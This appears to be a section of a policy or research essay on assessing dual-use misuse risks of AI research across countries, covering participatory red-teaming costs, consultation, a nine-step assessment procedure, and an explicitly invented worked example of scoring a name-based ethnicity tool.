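Wider participation costs less than one might expect. Rastogi and colleagues budgeted an average of $120 to $150 for each participant and supervisor over 12 weeks. For 524 participants, that is about $63,000 to $79,000, or $2.40 to $3.00 per harmful image, excluding supervisors, workshops and the research team's time. The universities in India paid fixed amounts, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt and offered extras such as certificates or internet data. Paying per prompt may encourage people to submit many easy cases instead of a few difficult ones. Tasawong and colleagues paid annotators $18 an hour, which they describe as above average.

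The work can also be distressing. Rastogi and colleagues let participants leave at any time without penalty and paid for a counsellor in Punjab, where about 39% of the students used the service. They did not fund one at the other three sites, where the need may have been just as great. Testing models for prejudice against one's own group can be a particular strain. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines both the psychological harm of this work and the benefits of helping to protect one's community. A panel of Tibetans asked to imagine how the police could use a dialect model would need similar support, as well as protection from being identified.

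Finding qualified people is often harder than paying them. Tasawong and colleagues could not recruit annotators who met their standards for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or East Timor. IMDA called annotation the most difficult part of its exercise and wanted more than one annotator for each regional language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. It rates 15 as fully ready for safety tests and another 10 as mostly ready, based on data, model performance and national policy.

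Partner institutions can help with recruitment. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise with more than 80 people from 14 countries, including Brunei, Cambodia and Laos, most of them working through a national university, agency or research centre. But such institutions tend to send people like their own staff. Japan's six participants in 2024 came from two leading universities, a national research centre, the government's AI Safety Institute and a deep-learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). They could explain much about bias in Japanese, but perhaps less about how it affects people such as migrant factory workers.

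Critics of such exercises object that consulting people does not give them power. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of public participation on a ladder and classed consultation as tokenism, because officials could listen and then do as they liked. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) notes that few ways of assessing harm from AI give the people affected a say in the response. The criticism mostly applies to the trials described here. Participants in Singapore could have caste added to the tests, but they could not make a company fix its model or delay a release. When the exercise returned in 2026, it covered leaks of confidential data instead of cultural bias.

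*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) uses the Singapore exercise as an example of how working with a public body can help civil society keep its power to set the agenda for AI. This is plausible where the regulator listens and is independent of the likely misuser, because a regulator can demand changes that volunteers cannot.

Consultation can also be useful when the people consulted have no veto. A researcher who learns from a Tibetan panel that her dialect model is dangerous may choose to withhold it. But she is free to ignore the panel, and a company with money at stake is more likely to do so. Stanford's panel had more influence because grants depended on its review. None of the model-testing trials gave affected people comparable power over a release, so we cannot learn from them how communities would use that power.

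## What a culturally competent assessment would have to include, with a worked example

The closest thing to a ready-made method is the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users identify who could be harmed, consider consulting those people, estimate how severe, widespread, reversible and probable each harm would be, and repeat the assessment when circumstances change. But the Council wrote it for systems with a known purpose and place of use. A research model that anyone can download could be used anywhere, and people who misuse it will disregard its intended purpose.

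### The requirements

The requirements below follow the order in which an assessor would meet them.

1. State whose harm counts. If an assessment leaves this out, readers tend to imagine people like themselves. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021), for applicants to EU research programmes, includes a question on whether disclosure could prejudice the interests of the EU or its member states. Other questions cover harm to people and to minorities, but not where those people live. An assessment of the Tibetan dialect model should name Tibetan speakers in China, and the relatives abroad who telephone them, before anyone scores anything. It should also make clear that a government's approval of a use does not stop it from counting as misuse.

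2. List the places where someone could use the work. Kaffee and colleagues' harm questions leave this out. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that reviewers found it more productive to examine a technology in a particular setting than on its own. A researcher can't study 190 countries. She can start with those where the people in her data live, then add any where a known body has a motive for misuse and no law to stop it. Her own country belongs on the list too, since American vision research feeds surveillance patents about as readily as Chinese research does. Three places are a sensible minimum, because two places differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their answers differ.

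3. Recruit assessors in those places, in their own languages, with pay and protection. The number depends on the job. *How many interviews are enough to identify metathemes* draws on a study of water problems with 132 people at four sites in different cultures. Sixteen or fewer interviews were enough to find the common themes at a site where people were fairly alike, while themes that cut across all the sites took 20 to 40. About 20 interviews would therefore do for a uniform community, but few countries are uniform. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, 20 random interviews will include two of its members on average and none at all 12% of the time, so the minority needs its own 20. Estimating percentages takes about 100 people per place. As for pay, 35 of the 44 survey papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed did not report whether participants received any.

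4. Collect local stories of misuse before showing anyone a fixed list of harms. Some of the African scientists whom Bezuidenhout interviewed would discuss misuse only after replacing the terrorist with a journalist. van Liemt and colleagues put an open question about the meaning of culture near the start of their questionnaire, so that their own categories would not influence the answers. In a pilot survey in six countries, Tahaei and colleagues had people write down a story they had heard about the risks of AI. An assessor of a name-sorting tool could ask who in town would like a list of everyone's ethnicity, and what happened the last time somebody had one. The fixed list comes afterwards, because nobody can compare places without some common questions. Stories do favour whatever was recently in the news, and they are easy to fake. The pilot team discarded 12 of 300 responses that looked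 AI-generated or copied from the internet.

5. Test that the questions mean the same thing everywhere. Before the pilot, the same team went through its questions with people who had spent most of their lives in countries where no team member had lived. They learned that a "story" in Japan might be a true event or a piece of gossip. Even a tiny panel can afford an afternoon of this, and can rate a few anchoring vignettes as well. Tests of measurement invariance need far more respondents, so a panel of 20 has to do without them.

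6. Record reasons as well as scores. One assessor may rate a tool 7 out of 10 because her police need no warrant, and another because he finds it insulting for a machine to guess his ancestry. A new warrant law should change the first score but not the second. Likelihood and severity need separate answers, and so does reversibility, which the Council of Europe treats as part of severity. Assessors should also be free to answer "unknown", as they can in Vennis and colleagues' questionnaire for microbiologists, because once someone has averaged the scores, a forced guess looks the same as knowledge.

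7. Report results by place, and by group within each place. Only 4% of van Liemt and colleagues' respondents put caste among the three identities that mattered most to their culture. A developer who saw only that figure might well ignore caste. In India the figure was 12%, and of all the people who chose caste, about 65% also considered it sensitive for AI to depict.

8. Give local reviewers a say in release. Participants in the Singapore trial had no such say, but grants at Stanford depend on the university's review. By late 2024 that review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. When the panel thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, it tells the funder. According to Stanford HAI, deliberate misuse came up in 61% of projects, and the exclusion of affected communities in 26%. One could make the second criticism of Stanford's own panel too, and a seat for someone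 from each listed place would be a cheap improvement.

9. Repeat the assessment when laws or governments change. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating theirs for a new project, an important change of plan, an unexpected result or a publication. All of these happen inside the research project. The Council of Europe adds changes in law, policy and society. A second assessment cannot recall a model that people have already copied, but it can stop the next version or warn the group at risk. It also helps to ask assessors the first time what would change their answer. If they reply that everything depends on the next election, the researcher should not rely on today's low score.

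### Two checklist questions, rewritten

The second question on Kaffee and colleagues' checklist is whether companies or government bodies could use the work for surveillance. A version that takes account of place might read:

> In each place on your list, who would want to use this work to watch people? What could they do with it that they cannot do now, and what would stop them? Who in each place gave you these answers?

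Their fourth question is whether someone could use the work to harm or oppress a group, marginalised groups above all. It could become:

> Which groups in each place could someone pick out, punish or exclude with this work? What do members of those groups expect would happen to them, and could they undo it?

The answer to both original questions is yes for the Tibetan dialect model and for the German one, but the answers to the new surveillance question differ. For the Tibetan model, an author would have to name the Chinese police and their power to tap telephones without a court warrant. For the German one, she might name the asylum office, whose applicants can at least contest a result. The last part of the question is the most awkward to answer, because an author who had relied on a Human Rights Watch report would have to say so, and readers would see that she had not spoken to any Tibetans.

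The new questions take longer to answer. Kaffee and colleagues kept theirs short, citing experience in medicine that simple checklists are the most effective at reducing human error. But a surgical checklist mostly catches steps that the team knows and might forget, whereas a researcher in Copenhagen probably never knew how police in Lhasa get permission for a wiretap.

### A worked example with invented figures

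This example is invented. A university team has built a tool that guesses people's ethnicity from their names, so that regulators can check whether banks turn down some groups more often than others. The team is considering three settings. In setting A, courts enforce a ban on discrimination, and the main worry is that landlords would use the tool to screen tenants. In setting B, employers would use it to screen job applicants, and few victims could afford to sue. In setting C, the police detain members of one minority, and the population register contains names but not ethnicity.

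Assessors in each setting estimate the chance that releasing the tool would lead to a misuse that would not otherwise happen. Police who can already sort names by hand, for example, gain less from a machine, so releasing it to them adds less risk. The Council of Europe similarly tells its users to consider the marginal risk that AI adds. The assessors then rate severity out of 10. Each estimate refers to the same number of exposed people, say 100,000, so expected harm reduces to likelihood × severity.

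| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely misuser | Landlords | Employers | Police |
| Chance of misuse | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Severity out of 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The team decided in advance not to release anything that scored above 1. A score of 1 could mean a certain harm of severity 1, or a one-in-ten chance of the worst harm on the scale. The decision now depends on how the team combines the three scores:

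| How much A, B and C count | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a typical survey sample (70%, 25%, 5%) | 0.07 + 0.075 + 0.18 | 0.33 | Release |
| Equally | (0.1 + 0.3 + 3.6) ÷ 3 | 1.33 | Withhold |
| By affected population (20%, 30%, 50%) | 0.02 + 0.09 + 1.8 | 1.91 | Withhold |
| Only the worst-off place | 3.6 | 3.6 | Withhold |

Each setting's affected-population weight is the share of all threatened people who live there. The team includes population in these weights and not in the separate scores, to avoid counting it twice.

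The survey-style weighting leads to approval of the tool even if every assessor judges her own country perfectly. Setting C accounts for 90% of the sum of the three scores but gets only 5% of the weight. If the weights of A and B kept their present ratio, C would need a weight of about 25% to change the decision.

The assessors in C could also be badly wrong about the 40% chance of misuse without changing the result under the worst-off rule, because their setting stays above the limit until that chance falls to about 11%. The severity ratings are less reliable. People rate extreme harms too close together on a short scale, as the Americans did in Jiang and colleagues' survey, so detention is probably much more than four and a half times as bad as losing a flat. A better scale would widen the gap between A and C.

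A panel from A that judged C at a distance might reach the opposite conclusion. If it guessed a 10% chance of misuse and a severity of 6, C would score 0.6 and pass.

The team could also release only part of the tool, much as the European Commission suggests publishing only part of the results. If the team left out the names used in C, the highest remaining score would be 0.3. This would not work if many of C's minority had fled to A, because their names would be in A's data too. Alternatively, the team could vet everyone who asked for the tool. If vetting cut the chance of misuse in C from 40% to 10%, the score there would drop to 0.9, just under the limit.

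### How to combine the judgements

The Council of Europe lets users of its assessment method decide how to combine severity and probability, whether by a formula, a grid or a set of rules. It suggests that they consider grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many. It does not settle what to do when a tool is safe in one country and dangerous in another.

Averaging prevents one eccentric panel from deciding the result, but it can hide a disaster in one place. Suppose the team added 17 more settings, each with a score of 0.1, and counted all 20 equally. The average would fall from 1.33 to 0.29, and the team could release the tool although nothing had changed for anyone in C. A developer could therefore get approval by adding enough safe countries.

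Judging by the worst-off place prevents this but creates the opposite problem. Suppose each panel has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a harmless tool above the limit. With three panels, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With 50 it is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so almost nothing would be released. If a second, independent panel checked every alarm, the chance would fall to about 12%. The rule also leaves out benefits, such as fairer loans in A, and gives a place with a thousand people at risk the same weight as one with ten million.

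The worst-off rule offers no protection if a government chooses the assessors. Suppose officials in C nominate ten people, nine of whom rate the severity at 1. The tenth, the only member of the minority, rates it at 9. The average severity is then 1.8, C's score falls from 3.6 to 0.72, and the tool passes. The assessment therefore has to identify the worst-off group as well as the worst-off place.

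A veto for the affected group would give the decision to the people a mistake would harm. But someone has to decide who speaks for the minority in C. Its members may disagree, or the police may pressure them to say the tool is fine. Borrowers in A whom banks reject are also affected, and a veto from C would deny them a way to prove discrimination.

Governments would probably claim a veto as well. If "affected" included officials embarrassed by research, C's interior ministry could block a study of which ethnic groups its police stop most often. Kaffee and colleagues cite a similar warning from Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, who argued in 2009 that people might exploit laws against dangerous research to serve parochial interests.

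Under the rights minimum, the researcher does not release the work openly if release would give a known body a clear route to torturing people, imprisoning them arbitrarily or punishing them for their ethnicity. No weighing, average score or approval can override this rule. The Council of Europe includes a similar early step, at which users can decide not to build a system because it is incompatible with human rights. The name tool fails in C before any multiplication, because the police there already detain people for their ethnicity and lack a quick way to find them.

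Applied carelessly, this rule would forbid nearly everything, since even a telephone directory helps police find people. The conditions about a known body and a clear route limit the rule, but they also make it miss misusers nobody has heard of yet. It is little help with the landlords in A or with most fraud. The Council notes that its references to human rights treaties apply only to states that have joined them, which makes sense for guidance to governments. But a researcher deciding what to publish can use the same short list of rights everywhere.

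None of these rules is good enough alone. A reasonable procedure would start with the rights minimum, using evidence that does not come from the government concerned. For work that passes, the assessor would take the score of the worst-off group in the worst-off place and have a second panel check anything above the limit. Members of that group could suspend a release but not block it permanently. The researcher would have to answer their reasons in writing, and a funder or other outside body would decide. Averages weighted by affected population would still help choose which projects to examine first.

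This procedure would sometimes delay harmless work. That is usually a smaller mistake than releasing something nobody can take back, although a borrower in A who needs the evidence now might reasonably disagree.

### Cost, stereotypes and danger

A small laboratory could afford some of this. Tahaei and colleagues paid each participant in their pilot $5 for a survey that took 22 minutes on average, so 50 people in each of six countries cost $1,500 before platform fees and salaries. But the participants were all fluent in English and recruited through one website, where the minority in C would be hard to find.

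Interviews with interpreters cost more. If we assume $100 per interview, 20 interviews in each of three places would cost $6,000. That would add about 1.5% to the average proposal in Stanford's review, which was worth a little over $400,000. For a researcher in Kampala with one small foreign grant, $6,000 could be the whole year's travel budget.

Sharing panels would help. In *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), several participants said that conference reviewers need to allow for institutions outside the United States that have no ethics board. Many supported a common ethics body that researchers could consult from the design of a study onwards. A similar body for AI could maintain panels in a dozen countries and lend them to any team that asked.

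Another objection is that country scores will turn into stereotypes about the people who live there. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes, but their own proposal for "cultural configuration files" shows how easily this happens. These files would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's region, so an atheist in a religious country would get settings based on the majority's views.

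Assessors can avoid the worst stereotyping by attaching every score to a tool, a place and a date, and by showing how much people there disagreed. It also helps to describe who might misuse the tool and how. For example, someone can check the claim that "the police in C could use this tool to find members of a minority", whereas "people in C are sensitive about ethnicity" is a stereotype that doesn't tell a researcher what to do.

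The danger to local assessors is more serious. A Tibetan in Lhasa who tells a foreign university how the police could misuse a dialect model takes a risk that no fee can compensate for. Removing her name may not protect her, since she may be the only Tibetan phonetician at her university, and a bank transfer from abroad leaves a record. The Council of Europe encourages assessors to publish their findings, where appropriate, and to keep stakeholders informed. In C, even a message telling someone that the report has been published could expose her.

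If a team cannot protect people, it should not recruit them. It can instead interview people who have left, along with lawyers and journalists who work on the country, and compare their accounts with court records. This evidence is weaker than testimony from inside the country, so the assessment should record that nobody in C took part. It must not leave C out of the average, because that would treat a lack of testimony as evidence of safety.

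The results could also help someone do harm, as van Liemt and colleagues feared their map of sensitivities might. A dual-use assessment may be even more useful for misuse, because it shows which agency lacks which tool and what that agency could do with it. Vennis and colleagues designed their questionnaire with this risk in mind, so researchers complete it anonymously and the answers stay on their own computers.

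If the whole assessment were secret, outsiders could not tell whether a funder had ignored its assessors. A workable compromise is to publish the decision, the places and the general kind of harm, and to let an independent reviewer read the rest. The stories people told should stay out of the public version unless they have already appeared in the press. In the example, the team could announce that it withheld the tool because of a risk of ethnic detention in one setting. It would not need to add that C's population register has no ethnicity column.

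### A short version and a full one

An author with one paper and no budget needs something smaller than a funder does:

| | For a single paper | For a funder or conference |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Three, including the author's own country | Three or more, chosen by someone other than the author |
| People | Five per place, from exposed groups or organisations that work with them | 20 interviews per exposed group, and 100 raters per place for any percentages |
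| Questions | One open question, then the two rewritten ones | Local stories, then a shared list of harms, after testing the wording |
| Answers | Yes, no or unknown, with a reason | Likelihood and severity, by place and group, with reasons |
| Decision | Rights minimum; any other grave "yes" or "unknown" goes to a full review | Rights minimum, then the worst-off group, with power to suspend release |
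| Repeat | Before release and before each new version | Also when a law or government changes |

Five people are enough to find dangers that are common knowledge locally. If one person in three would mention a particular danger, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 87%. If only one in twenty would, the chance is 23%. The short version can therefore give an author a good reason to stop, but finding no dangers with it is weak evidence that the work is safe. An author who can't find five people in a place should answer "unknown" for that place.

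A funder is better placed than a conference to run the full version, because it can act before the work exists. Stanford HAI advised the US National Science Foundation to save time by adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels instead of setting up a separate process. It also suggested recruiting reviewers for particular projects when the ethical questions require it. For a project on names or dialects, these could be people from the places on the list.

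Funders could build on existing work in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, carried out between 2022 and 2026 in partnership with a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The systems assessed included a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda from photographs and one that maps crops in the Indian state of Telangana. A public guide describes the method.

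These assessments put misuse in the same category as security. One team had carefully checked its system's answers but had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. An assessor looking for attacks on the system could easily overlook a police force that uses it without altering how it works. A funder adapting the guide would need to add questions about such users.

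A conference has less power, because authors have often put their paper and code online before reviewers see them. It can still refuse to host a model or ask for a restricted release. It could also require the short version at submission if it announced the rule a year ahead. An author who learns of the rule a week before the deadline will not have time to find 15 people in three countries, and will probably ask five nearby colleagues instead.
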